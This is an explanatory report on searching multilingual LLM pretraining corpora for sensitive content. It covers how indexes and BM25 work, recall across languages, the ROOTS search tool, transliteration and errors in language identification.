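# Searching Multilingual Training Data for Sensitive Content

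## How training text is searched, and where language comes in

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting text that people have already written, one piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous collection called a pretraining corpus, which comes mostly from the public web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, archives web pages and releases them for free as a series of snapshots. Dataset builders extract the text, remove duplicates and poor pages, and publish the rest. OpenAI's GPT-3 drew more than 80% of its tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) from Common Crawl, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025).

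Training corpora are too large for anyone to read in full, so anyone checking one for dangerous, private or abusive text has to search it by machine. Auditors have mostly searched English text with English queries.

### Why auditors search

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model that had never read material that could help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents that stand in for such material, then searched an English web corpus of 500 billion tokens for those terms. They deleted the 8.42% of documents that contained at least two of the terms and trained a model on the rest. The model withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to put the knowledge back, and the filtering did no visible damage to its other abilities. On a multilingual corpus, the same list would miss a Korean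 document on the same subject unless at least two of the terms appeared in it unchanged.

Altemir Marinas and colleagues give further reasons to search training data. Researchers showed in 2021 that outsiders could recover names, telephone numbers and email addresses from the model GPT-2 by querying it. The same year, Luccioni and Viviano examined 1% of Common Crawl's files and found hate speech on 2–6% of pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%. Propagandists can also put text into a corpus deliberately. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024, flooding search results and web crawls with pro-Kremlin text. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter the answers, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can run it without a filter. Altemir Marinas and colleagues therefore treat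 knowledge of the training data as the main defence for open models.

### What an index does

The simplest way to search a corpus is to read all of it for each query. This takes time proportional to the size of the corpus, which is impractical at tens of terabytes. An index is a data structure, built once in advance, that lets later searches go straight to the matching places.

The most common kind of index, the inverted index, works like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it lists the documents that contain the word and the positions where it occurs. A suffix array instead sorts every position in the corpus by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so a search can find them by repeatedly halving the range left to check.

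Storage used to be the obstacle because earlier suffix-array indexes took up about six times as much space as the text itself. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 44% of the text's size by using an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine, and can count a short phrase's occurrences in under half a second. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a suffix array that needs only one disk read per exact query and runs about 33 times faster than infini-gram, a well-known earlier tool.

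The query now limits what an auditor can find more than speed does. Xu and colleagues index the raw bytes of the text, so their tool handles any script equally well, but it returns only text with the same bytes as the query. A search for "bicycle" therefore won't find the Russian translation, which has no bytes in common with the English word. Tools built on an inverted index first use software called an analyser to split text into words and normalise them, and its rules may suit some languages and scripts much better than others.

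### Exact search, ranked search, recall and precision

Exact search returns only text that contains the query character for character. Ranked search scores documents by the query words they share and lists the best first. Most ranked search uses a formula called BM25, whose usual form is:

score(D) = Σ IDF(q) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × |D| / avg))

The sum runs over the words q in the query. f is the number of times q occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length, avg is the average document length in the corpus, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(q) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. A document scores higher if it repeats a query word (with diminishing returns), if the word is rare, and if the document is short. A document that contains none of the query words scores zero, even if its meaning is close to the query's.

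Recall and precision measure how well a search did. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search found, and precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Suppose an auditor searches a corpus of six documents for everything about repairing bicycles, using the query "bicycle repair".

| Document | Relevant? | Exact search | Ranked search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A guide to bicycle repair" | yes | found | found |
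| "Repair your bicycle at home" | yes | missed | found |
| "Fixing a flat bike tyre" | yes | missed | missed |
| "Fahrrad selbst reparieren" (German: "repairing a bicycle yourself") | yes | missed | missed |
| "Bicycle race results" | no | – | found |
| "Watch repair in the old town" | no | – | found |

Exact search finds one of the four relevant documents and nothing else, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. Ranked search finds four documents, two of them relevant, so its precision and recall are both 50%. It would rank the two relevant ones first, because only they contain both words. An auditor who thinks to search for "bike" can find the third relevant document, but no English synonym will find the fourth.

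Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched a small Swiss German corpus for 53 abusive terms. Queries returned 210 documents on average when they accepted any word of a term and 21 when they required the whole phrase.

Precision is easier to check than recall, because an auditor can read a sample of the hits. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar by machine in a later, smaller stage of their training data. Their word list flagged 9.36% of documents, and a classifier that judged the meaning of each flagged document upheld about half of them. Recall depends on relevant documents that the search missed, so auditors usually estimate it by assembling a test set of documents already known to be relevant and counting how many the search catches. The result holds only for the kinds of document in the test set, so an all-English set doesn't measure recall in other languages.

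### The language mix of two corpora

FineWeb, an English dataset that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Its builders scored every page with a language identifier, a classifier that guesses the language of a text, and kept those that scored at least 0.65 for English. About 40% of documents passed. The other 60% became the source for FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus of 20 terabytes and 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *FineWeb2*, 2025). Its six largest languages, with two smaller ones for comparison, are as follows.

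| Language | Documents (millions) | Words (billions) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 699 | 589 | 5.82 TB |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 | 544 | 2.42 TB |
| German | 496 | 262 | 1.51 TB |
| Spanish | 441 | 262 | 1.32 TB |
| Japanese | 400 | 331 | 1.50 TB |
| French | 360 | 221 | 1.11 TB |
| Hindi | 22 | 11 | 0.12 TB |
| Swahili | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.003 TB |

Language shares depend on whether an auditor counts documents or bytes. Russian has 1.4 times as many documents as German but 3.9 times as many bytes, partly because the standard encoding uses two bytes for each Cyrillic letter and one for most Latin letters.

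A model also isn't necessarily trained on the corpus in these proportions. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model that used FineWeb2, puts the six largest languages at about 60% of the documents in the version used. But for 20 languages with plenty of data, the model's developers kept only the best 10% or 33% of documents, which increased the share of all the other languages.

Common Crawl, the web archive underlying both corpora, also leans towards English. Its crawler requests English content from websites, according to one of its crawl announcements. In December 2024, Common Crawl launched a project to address the overrepresentation of English by inviting speakers of other languages to contribute.

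### Audits that cover only English

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), the best-known general audit of training text, applies sixteen analyses, including counts of toxic language and personal data, to ten English corpora. The largest, at 14.7 terabytes, is the English part of mC4, a multilingual corpus. The team left out mC4's other languages, although they were available.

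Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) also limited *Towards Safer Pretraining* to English, leaving "multilingual analysis for future work". They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni model to judge three million web pages for hate, self-harm, illegal activity, sexual exploitation and other harms. It classed 4.1% of the pages from Common Crawl as toxic, against 2.1% for C4 (a filtered corpus from Google) and 3.9% for FineWeb. On 491 pages that experts had labelled by hand, the method had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. These are good figures for a hard task, but they apply only to English pages. The team adds that its categories do not account for what particular cultures find offensive. Translating the instructions into other languages would not fix this.

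Safety research as a whole is also skewed toward English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found the gap between languages was growing. Both reviews cover datasets and papers about how models behave, so they are only indirect evidence about corpus audits.

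Some searches have covered languages other than English. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed the Italian, German, French and Swiss German parts of FineWeb2 and searched them with word lists in the local languages, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) extended full-text search to the training data of Apertus. The lists in the first study had 75 terms for French, 53 for German and 24 for Italian, and a shorter list will probably miss more. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) examined 11 Chinese corpora and does not claim that its measurements apply to other languages. Its method looks for suspicious single tokens, and a small trial suggested that English would need analysis of whole phrases or sentences. Methods built for English may work just as poorly on other languages.

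### Recall across languages

A simple formula shows how much a search can miss when its queries suit only some of the languages in a corpus. For each language, let:

- w be the share of all relevant documents that are in that language;
- a be the share of those documents that carry the right language label;
- r be the recall of the queries used in that language, among the correctly labelled documents.

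The share of all relevant documents that the search finds is then the sum over languages:

overall recall = Σ w × a × r

Of 1,000 relevant documents, 1,000 × w are in a given language, say German. If the auditor runs German queries only on text labelled German, they miss every German document with the wrong label, which leaves the fraction a. The queries then find the fraction r of those. If the auditor searches all the text regardless of label, a is 1. The formula slightly underestimates the number of documents found because it counts every mislabelled one as lost, while a query in another language will occasionally match one by chance.

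In an invented example, 70% of the relevant material is in English, where English queries have a recall of 0.9. The other 30% is in other languages, where the same queries have a recall of 0.02 because a few pages contain an English phrase or a product name. Labels play no part, so a is 1. Overall recall is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.636. Of 1,000 relevant documents, the search finds 636 and misses 364, of which 294 are not in English. An auditor who tests the queries only on English documents would measure a recall of 90%. Precision would not reveal the gap either, because nearly all the documents the search returns may be relevant.

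Even perfect English queries, with a recall of 1, would lift the total only to about 71%. Queries in the other languages with a recall of just 0.5 would lift it to 78%. If a fifth of the documents in those languages were mislabeled and the auditor searched by label, the total would fall to 75%.

The result depends heavily on w, the quantity auditors know least about. The language shares of a corpus are a poor substitute for w, because harmful material need not be distributed across languages in the same way as ordinary text. If it did follow the 40–60 split that Penedo and colleagues found in Common Crawl, the same English queries would find about 37% of it. That figure is also only an illustration, because the 60% includes noise and English pages that scored below the threshold. To estimate w properly, an auditor would have to draw a random sample in each language and have people who read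 that language judge it.

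## The ROOTS search tool: scripts, word boundaries and transliteration

ROOTS is a 1.6-terabyte training corpus in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, an open research collaboration, assembled it to train BLOOM, a multilingual language model. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki et al., 2023) describes a search engine that covers the whole corpus. The tool was the first to offer both ranked and exact search over the training corpus of an existing large language model. Piktus and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already put a searchable index of C4, an English corpus, online.

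The tool no longer runs. Its public page on Hugging Face, *roots-search*, shows a runtime error, and the code last changed about three years ago. Someone with access to ROOTS could rebuild the tool from the public server code, although the ranked indexes alone take up 2.5 terabytes. The design is still worth studying because the paper names the analyser behind each index, so readers can work out what a query in each language would miss.

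### Two routes for a query

By default, the tool runs a ranked search with BM25. The paper calls this "fuzzy search", but it has no tolerance for misspellings. ROOTS consists of 498 datasets, each tagged with a language or language group, and the team used these tags to sort the text into 13 indexes. One covers the Indic languages of South Asia, one the Niger-Congo languages of Africa and one code. The other ten each hold a single language. A user can pick one language, search all of them, or let a classifier guess the language of the query.

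Putting a query in double quotes runs an exact search, which uses one suffix array for the whole corpus, across all languages. Matches must have the same capitalization and punctuation as the query. Because a suffix array covers every position in the text, exact search also finds the query inside longer words.

The tool translates nothing, whether the auditor searches one language or all of them. If an auditor searches for "bicycle repair" in English, the English index returns snippets that contain either word or a variant such as "bicycles" or "repaired". If the auditor selects all languages, the tool runs the same English words against every index and lists the results for each separately. A French snippet about repairing a "vélo" scores zero, while one that quotes the name of an English shop scores well because English words are rare in the French index. The auditor sees results from many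 languages, most of them matched on a stray English phrase, and could easily mistake this for multilingual coverage.

An exact search for the same phrase gives the total number of matches and lists them in random order. The search is case-sensitive, so it misses "Bicycle repair" at the start of a sentence.

English queries are least reliable for showing that something is absent from ROOTS. When given a nonsense question about the Golden Gate Bridge crossing Egypt, BLOOM answered that the bridge had travelled from San Francisco to Cairo in the 19th century. Piktus and colleagues searched ROOTS and found no mention of anything making that journey, so they treated the answer as the model's invention. They were surely right about the bridge, but an English search provides little evidence about text in the other 45 languages. The same reasoning would fail for a rumour that circulated mainly in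 Arabic or Vietnamese.

Splitting the index by language can make results more relevant. The developer of Marginalia Search (2025), an independent web search engine, chose separate indexes when adding German, French and Swedish because words that exist in two languages bring up irrelevant pages in a shared index. For example, "salt" and "lag" together lead to esports in English and to preserving food in Swedish. But with separate indexes, the searcher has to choose a language first, and covering every language takes one query per index. This is a bigger problem for auditors, who often don't know which language harmful text is in, than for people searching the web, who usually know which language they want to read.

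The split also depends on accurate language tags. Piktus and colleagues found Danish and Ukrainian text in ROOTS, although the corpus lists neither language. The text came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the web collection OSCAR and academic PDFs. The tool has no Danish or Ukrainian index, so this text is indexed under other languages, and an auditor with a Ukrainian query has no obvious index to choose. Exact search ignores the tags and would find the text, but an auditor relying on the official list of languages would have no reason to search in Ukrainian.

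### What the analysers lose

The team ran the text for each ranked index through an analyser from Lucene, an open-source search library. A typical analyser puts words in lower case and strips common endings, so that one query finds both "bicycle" and "bicycles". These rules are rough even in English, where they can reduce "universe" and "university" to the same form, as the developer of Marginalia Search points out. For five of the 13 indexes, the analyser has no language-specific rules and only splits text at spaces.

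| Index | Documents (millions) | Text (GB) | Analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.8 | 259 | Chinese |
| Indic languages | 85.0 | 70 | spaces only |
| English | 77.0 | 470 | English |
| Spanish | 67.0 | 172 | Spanish |
| French | 58.8 | 204 | French |
| Vietnamese | 34.1 | 43 | spaces only |
| Portuguese | 32.0 | 78 | Portuguese |
| Programming code | 26.2 | 173 | spaces only |
| Arabic | 15.2 | 74 | Arabic |
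| Indonesian | 12.5 | 20 | Indonesian |
| Catalan | 6.1 | 17 | Spanish |
| Basque | 5.1 | 2.4 | spaces only |
| Niger-Congo languages | 1.2 | 0.5 | spaces only |

Leaving out code, the indexes that only split at spaces hold 22% of the documents and 8% of the text.

**Inflection.** Splitting at spaces treats every form of a word as a separate word. The Hindi for "bicycle" is साइकिल, its plural is साइकिलें, and the plural becomes साइकिलों before a postposition (like a preposition, but placed after the noun). A ranked search for साइकिल finds neither of the other forms. Hindi writers also often put the full stop (।) directly after the last word, and splitting at spaces leaves it attached, so the search can miss even an exact match at the end of a sentence. In Basque, *etxe* is "house", *etxean* is "in the house" and *etxetik* is "from the house". In Swahili, the start of the word changes, as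 in *kitabu* ("book") and *vitabu* ("books"), so rules that strip endings would not help.

Catalan text goes through the Spanish analyser, which works for only some words. Spanish rules remove -a and -es, so they match the Catalan *bicicleta* with its plural, *bicicletes*. They do not match *camió* ("lorry") with its plural, *camions*, because Spanish forms this plural differently (*camión*, *camiones*). Catalan also joins its article to a following vowel, as in *l'aigua* ("the water"). An analyser without a rule for this keeps *l'aigua* as one word, so a search for *aigua* misses it. An auditor could easily overlook these losses, because Catalan is close enough to Spanish that spot checks would look fine.

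**Compounds.** German is not among the ROOTS languages, but it is the third-largest in FineWeb2, and any ranked index of it has the same difficulty with compounds. "Bicycle repair" can be a single German word, *Fahrradreparatur*, and a search for *Fahrrad* misses it unless the analyser splits compounds. Exact search looks inside words, so it finds *Fahrrad* at the start of the compound. But it is case-sensitive, so a search for *Reparatur*, capitalised as German nouns are, does not match the lowercase *reparatur* in the second half.

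**Scripts without spaces.** Chinese text has no spaces between words, so software has to decide where each word begins and ends. A common shortcut is to cut the text into overlapping pairs of characters. The *Language Detection* page for Apache Tika, an open-source text-extraction toolkit, describes this method for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and Lucene's general analyser for these languages uses it. The ROOTS paper lists its Chinese analyser only as "zh", so the example that follows assumes character pairs.

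Ranked search splits 自行车, the simplified Chinese word for "bicycle", into the pairs 自行 ("by oneself") and 行车 ("driving a vehicle"), so it also returns text about driving. In the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, the word is 自行車, and only the first pair still matches. ROOTS puts simplified and traditional text in one index, but this does not convert one into the other. Even with conversion, a search for 自行车 would not match 腳踏車, the everyday word for a bicycle in Taiwan. Exact search finds every 自行车 despite the lack of spaces between words, but it needs a separate query for each written form.

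For ranked search, the team cut documents into snippets of at most 128 words. The average English snippet holds about 680 bytes of text, while the average Chinese one holds about 2,300, or roughly 775 characters. That is far more than 128 words, probably because the software counted words by spaces, which Chinese doesn't put between words. BM25 ignores word order, so in a longer snippet two parts of a query can match in unrelated passages.

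Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables rather than between words. "Bicycle" is *xe đạp*, but *xe* alone means "vehicle", and the index doesn't record that the two syllables form one word. A ranked search for *xe đạp* therefore also returns text about cars and motorcycles.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, sometimes allows more than one way to store text that looks the same. The *ạ* in Vietnamese *đạp* can be one character or a plain *a* followed by a separate dot. In Urdu, an Indic language, the word for "bicycle", سائیکل, contains a *y* and a *k* that each have an Arabic lookalike with a different number, so the word can be encoded in four ways, depending on the keyboard. Splitting text at spaces doesn't unify them, and exact search treats them as four different strings. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) notes that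 Indic text also exists in older encodings such as ISCII, an Indian standard. A Unicode query matches such text only if someone has converted it to Unicode.

Writers can exploit the same weakness by swapping a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "с" in "bicycle". In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) made such swaps at random in Czech, Slovak and English sentences and ran four language identifiers on the results. Most still recognised Czech and Slovak, with F1 scores above 0.9 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). A document altered this way would keep its correct language label, but an exact search for the original spelling would miss the altered word.

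Analysers can match many of these variants by normalising text before indexing, but the right rule differs by language. For example, removing accents helps in some languages but merges unrelated words in others.

### One name in eight spellings

A place name is a good test because it keeps its meaning in every language and needs no translation in the ordinary sense. The table lists eight spellings of one Ukrainian town's name. The last column gives the edit distance from the usual English spelling, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, ignoring capitalization.

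| Spelling | Where it is usual | Edits from "Chernobyl" |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | English, from Russian | 0 |
| Chornobyl | English, from Ukrainian | 1 |
| Tschernobyl | German | 2 |
| Czarnobyl | Polish | 2 |
| Чернобыль | Russian | 9 |
| Чорнобиль | Ukrainian | 9 |
| 切尔诺贝利 | mainland China | 9 |
| 車諾比 | Taiwan | 9 |

Searching for "Chernobyl" with either of the ROOTS tool's search methods finds only that spelling. A search that allowed two edits would find all four Latin spellings but none in other scripts. Changing "Chernobyl" to "Чернобыль" takes nine edits, one for each letter, because the computer stores even the three Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones as different characters.

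A two-edit limit also doesn't cover every language written in the Latin alphabet. It covers French *Tchernobyl* and Spanish *Chernóbil*, but Catalan *Txernòbil* is four edits away. A higher limit would bring in more false matches, and short words already produce them at two edits, where "bike" matches "like" and "time".

An auditor who already knows the spellings can do better with exact search. All four Latin forms contain "rnobyl", so one query finds them all. The Cyrillic fragment "рноб" matches both the Russian and the Ukrainian name. It also matches inflected forms such as the Russian *в Чернобыле* ("in Chernobyl"), which a search for the full dictionary form would miss because the last letter changes. However, it also matches the unrelated word *чернобровый* ("black-browed"). With one query for each Chinese name, four queries cover all eight spellings.

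Letter-by-letter conversion can also match names across alphabets. Under common English conventions, Чернобыль becomes "Chernobyl" and Чорнобиль becomes "Chornobyl", both within one edit of the query. This doesn't work for Chinese. In pinyin, the official romanization of Mandarin, the mainland name becomes "qie'ernuobeili" and the Taiwanese name becomes "chenuobi", which is still four edits from the query. The two Chinese names share no characters as written, and only one (诺) after conversion to simplified script. An auditor therefore needs a list of names in each language, including the different ones used in Taiwan and mainland China.

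### Transliteration with rules and without

The same difficulty affects ordinary words when people write a language in a script other than its usual one. Software can handle this when the letters of the two scripts correspond in a fixed way. Serbian has two alphabets in everyday use, and each of the 30 Cyrillic letters has one Latin equivalent, so бицикл ("bicycle") becomes *bicikl* by simple substitution. Converting Latin to Cyrillic is slightly harder because three of the Latin equivalents have two letters. The pair *nj* usually stands for the single Cyrillic letter њ, but in *injekcija* ("injection") it stands for two separate letters, нј. A short list of exceptions handles most such cases, and an auditor can produce a Serbian query list in both alphabets with little effort.

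Hindi written in Latin letters has no fixed spelling rules. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives four attested spellings of a word that means "complete" in both Hindi and Urdu: *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* and *sumpoorn*. In the spelling dictionaries the paper uses for 11 South Asian languages, words have 2.8 Latin spellings on average, ranging from 1.7 to 4.2 by language. At 2.8 spellings per word, a three-word phrase has about 22 versions (2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8), and an exact search for one misses the rest.

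Arabic speakers developed their own Latin spelling, often called Arabizi, when early phones could not display Arabic script. It uses numerals for sounds that English and French lack, such as 7 for a strong *h*. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) lists four spellings of the Arabic for "my love": *7abibi*, *7bibi*, *7bbi* and *7abebe*. Writers can include or omit the first vowel, write the second as *i*, as *e* or not at all, and end with *i* or *e*. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, or 24 if the opening 7 can also be an *h*, and each further ambiguous letter multiplies the total. People don't use all these combinations, but an earlier study the paper cites found 69 spellings of a single phrase, "God willing", in Algerian comments.

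Habit limits how many spellings people use. Keleg and colleagues asked speakers of five dialects to write 210 common words in Latin letters and received an average of about 21 answers per word. The number of different spellings per word ranged from 3.8 in Lebanon to 6.6 in Algeria. Of 25 people who wrote the Egyptian word for "law", 13 chose *qanoon*, five *qanon*, three *kanoon*, and four used three other spellings. In this small sample, a query for *qanoon* alone would have a recall of 52%, and adding the next two spellings would raise it to 84%. A short list of common spellings can therefore find many of a word's occurrences, if someone has collected the list from speakers of the right dialect.

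Transliterated spellings vary widely between Arabic dialects. Speakers from Lebanon and Tunisia both wrote the word قديم ("old"), which has a single spelling in Arabic script. The Lebanese wrote *adim*, *2adim* or *kadeem*, and the Tunisians *9dim*, *gdim*, *kdim*, *9adim* or *gdime*. The two groups shared no spellings, so a whole-word search for the Lebanese ones would miss every Tunisian example. The use of numerals also varies, with 8 usually standing for a *gh* sound in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia, and for an *h* in Algeria and Morocco.

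Searching for fragments helps less here than it did with Chernobyl, because the string "adim" occurs in "Vladimir" as well as in *2adim* and *9adim*. Some whole words are also ambiguous. *Matar* can mean "airport" or "rain" in several Arabic dialects, but it means "to kill" in Spanish, so a Spanish list of violent words would also match Arabic messages about rain.

### How much romanised text corpora hold

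People often write South Asian languages in Latin letters. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of social media in which 93% of native Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin letters and 3% were in Devanagari, the usual script. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were in Latin letters. These figures come from informal writing and would be far too high for news sites or government pages. They are most relevant to forums, comment sections and social media, which are also likely to contain abuse and private details.

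Arabizi may be in decline. In the survey by Keleg and colleagues, more people reported using it less since they started texting than reported using it more. The survey recruited 189 people through social media and research mailing lists, so it cannot represent whole countries, and another study found wide use among young Egyptians. A decline would also affect only new text, and Common Crawl's snapshots include pages from years when people used Arabizi more.

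Published corpora contain much less romanised text than these habits would suggest. Benton and colleagues counted romanised sentences in two web corpora, MADLAD-400 and GlotCC. MADLAD-400 is multilingual and has a "noisy" version and a more heavily filtered "clean" version. GlotCC keeps documents that the language identifier GlotLID labelled with high confidence.

| Romanised language | MADLAD-400, noisy | MADLAD-400, clean | GlotCC |
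|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 22.6 million | 1.2 million | 32,400 |
| Telugu | 4.4 million | 269,100 | 16,100 |
| Malayalam | 3.5 million | 77,300 | 3,500 |
| Tamil | 3.4 million | 142,700 | 4,500 |
| Bengali | 1.3 million | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| Urdu | none | none | 84,600 |
| Marathi | none | none | 1,700 |

The count for Hindi ranges from 32,400 to 22.6 million sentences, a factor of about 700, depending on the collection and its filters. The true count is hard to place within that range. Adding the MADLAD text to a language identifier's training data made it slightly worse, which suggests that many of the sentences are mislabelled. Adding the GlotCC text improved the identifier, so its labels are probably more accurate, but a strict threshold discards text that the classifier is unsure about. GlotCC also has more romanised Urdu than Hindi, and some of the text labelled Urdu may well be Hindi,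 since classifiers often confuse the two in Latin letters.

The collection method also limits what anyone can count. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had volunteers label web text in 109 languages, but used existing language identifiers to choose most of the pages. They call this a key limitation because it selects only text that an identifier already recognises. Benton and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which identifiers miss romanised text, corpora leave it out, and developers then train the next identifiers on those corpora.

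Corpora can label romanised text separately. Penedo and colleagues label the text in FineWeb2 by both language and script, so Standard Arabic has one label for Arabic script and another for Latin script. Whether a document gets the right label depends on the language identifier.

Language identifiers do poorly on romanised text. Tichý and Libovický used a program to convert Wikipedia sentences in Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Serbian into Latin letters. Four identifiers scored almost perfectly on the original sentences, but on the converted ones, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID scored 0 for all five languages. GCLD3 reached an F1 of 0.76 for Russian and 0.68 for Bulgarian but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. All four always return some language, so they label romanised text they don't recognise as another language instead of leaving it unlabelled. The Serbian result is the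 most troubling, because Serbian is normally written in Latin letters as well as Cyrillic. For the other languages, the test may exaggerate the problem, since a program's spelling differs from what people type.

Language identifiers built for South Asian languages do much better on romanised text, though still worse than on the usual scripts. Benton and colleagues report that the best system in an earlier benchmark correctly labelled nearly 99% of sentences in their usual scripts and 80.4% in Latin letters. They raised the accuracy on Latin letters to 92.2%, mainly by training a simple classifier on artificial romanised text in which the same word appeared in several spellings. Their test sentences came only from 20 South Asian languages, whereas a classifier on the open web must also separate romanised Hindi from English, Indonesian and spam.

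Some of the romanised text in newer corpora is machine-generated. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes training text that Google's Gemma 4 romanised from translations in 12 Indic languages. For *Nile-Chat* (2025), an Egyptian Arabic model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku converted Arabic script into Arabizi. Machine spelling tends to be more regular, so an auditor who tests queries on it will probably overestimate their recall. The identifier that scored 80.4% on sentences romanised by people scored 96.0% when a program had romanised the same test set.

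Benton and colleagues found that their baseline classifier correctly labelled 60% of romanised Hindi sentences and their best artificially trained one 86%. Suppose an auditor has a good list of Latin spellings that finds half of the relevant romanised Hindi documents. If the auditor searches only text labelled as Hindi, the recall formula from the previous section gives 0.60 × 0.5 = 30% with the baseline classifier and 0.86 × 0.5 = 43% with the better one. The real loss from labels may be smaller, because whole documents are easier to label than single sentences. Searching the entire corpus regardless of label, as the exact route in ROOTS does, would raise recall to 50%, the most that this list of spellings allows.

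## Wrong language labels in web corpora

Language identifiers also mislabel text written in its usual script. An auditor who searches by language can find only the documents with the correct label, and in a few large corpora, a few languages have no correctly labeled documents.

### How a language identifier works

Most language identifiers for web text rely on character n-grams, which are short runs of neighbouring characters. The two-letter runs in "bicycle" are *bi*, *ic*, *cy*, *yc*, *cl* and *le*. GlotLID, the identifier used for FineWeb2, uses runs of two to five characters, and "bicycle" contains 18 of them.

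Each run and word has a list of numbers. To label a text, the software adds up the lists for all its runs and words, then uses a final set of weights to turn the total into a score for each language it can identify. The scores add up to 1, and the language with the highest score becomes the label. During training, the software adjusts the numbers until the right language usually gets the highest score on sample texts.

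Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2023), in *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, trained an identifier called OpenLID this way on 121 million lines in 201 languages. Training took under two hours on one machine, and OpenLID classified about 9,000 lines a second. Corpus builders need that speed because web crawls are so large. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, estimated that labeling a single Common Crawl snapshot with GlotLID would take 340 hours with 48 parallel processes. Penedo and colleagues ruled out more accurate neural networks for FineWeb2 as too slow and expensive.

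Builders usually also set a confidence threshold and discard documents whose best score falls below it. The multilingual corpus mC4 used 0.7 for every language. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text filtered at different thresholds and found that no single value suits all languages. Arabic and Russian did best above 0.8, while Swahili did best at about 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the text labelled Swahili. For each language in FineWeb2, they therefore took the median score minus one standard deviation (a measure of spread) and limited the result to the range 0.3 to 0.9. A language with a median of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would get a threshold of 0.7.

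### Where identifiers fail

Language identifiers score very well on clean text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight, and GlotLID reached an F1 of 0.97 on professionally translated sentences in 204 languages. On web text labelled by volunteers, it reached 0.69 across the 96 languages in that text that it covers, and 0.60 when the languages it doesn't cover were scored as zero. Some of the drop probably reflects the choice of languages, since the volunteers concentrated on those that existing tools handle badly.

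Short texts are hard to label because they contain few runs to add up. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenLID-v3* that errors on a Norwegian test often came from dates, foreign words and names that could appear in any language written in the Latin alphabet. People struggle with short texts too. Volunteers working with Ortiz Suarez and colleagues labelled the line "Post a Comment" variously as English, Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese and Swahili, presumably because it appeared on pages in those languages.

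Closely related languages share many character sequences and whole words. Tichý and Libovický collected sentences, six to eight words long on average, that native speakers or advanced students judged correct in both languages of a pair. A language identifier that has to assign one label to such a sentence usually assigns the language with more text online.

| Sentences correct in both | fastText | OpenLID | GlotLID |
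|---|---|---|---|
| Czech and Slovak | 38% Czech, 62% Slovak | 91% Czech, 9% Slovak | 83% Czech, 17% Slovak |
| Spanish and Catalan | 76% Spanish, 15% Catalan | 72% Spanish, 1% Catalan | 81% Spanish, 12% Catalan |
| Portuguese and Galician | 85% Portuguese, 15% Galician | 68% Portuguese, 31% Galician | 97% Portuguese, 2% Galician |

GlotLID labelled the remaining sentences as other languages. Neither label is wrong for a sentence like this, but a Galician search restricted to text labelled Galician would miss nearly all the text that GlotLID labelled Portuguese. Whole documents are easier to label, because a longer text usually contains some word that only one of the two languages uses.

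Some languages are hard for people to tell apart in writing too. OpenLID scored an F1 of 0.006 on Yue Chinese (Cantonese) because it labelled nearly all the Yue test sentences as Chinese in traditional characters. Burchell and colleagues consulted four native speakers, who could not reliably distinguish the two in formal writing. The test sentences were formal, while much of the Yue training text was colloquial.

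A language identifier can't return a language that is missing from its list, so it gives the text another label or a low score. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) found in *Language ID in the Wild* that most of the text labelled Uyghur, a Turkic language of western China, in their crawl was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. Their identifier had learned those two languages only in Cyrillic. Fedorova and colleagues describe "trash bin" languages, whose labels collect text that fits nowhere else. Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy, was one of these in HPLT 3.0, a large European web corpus.

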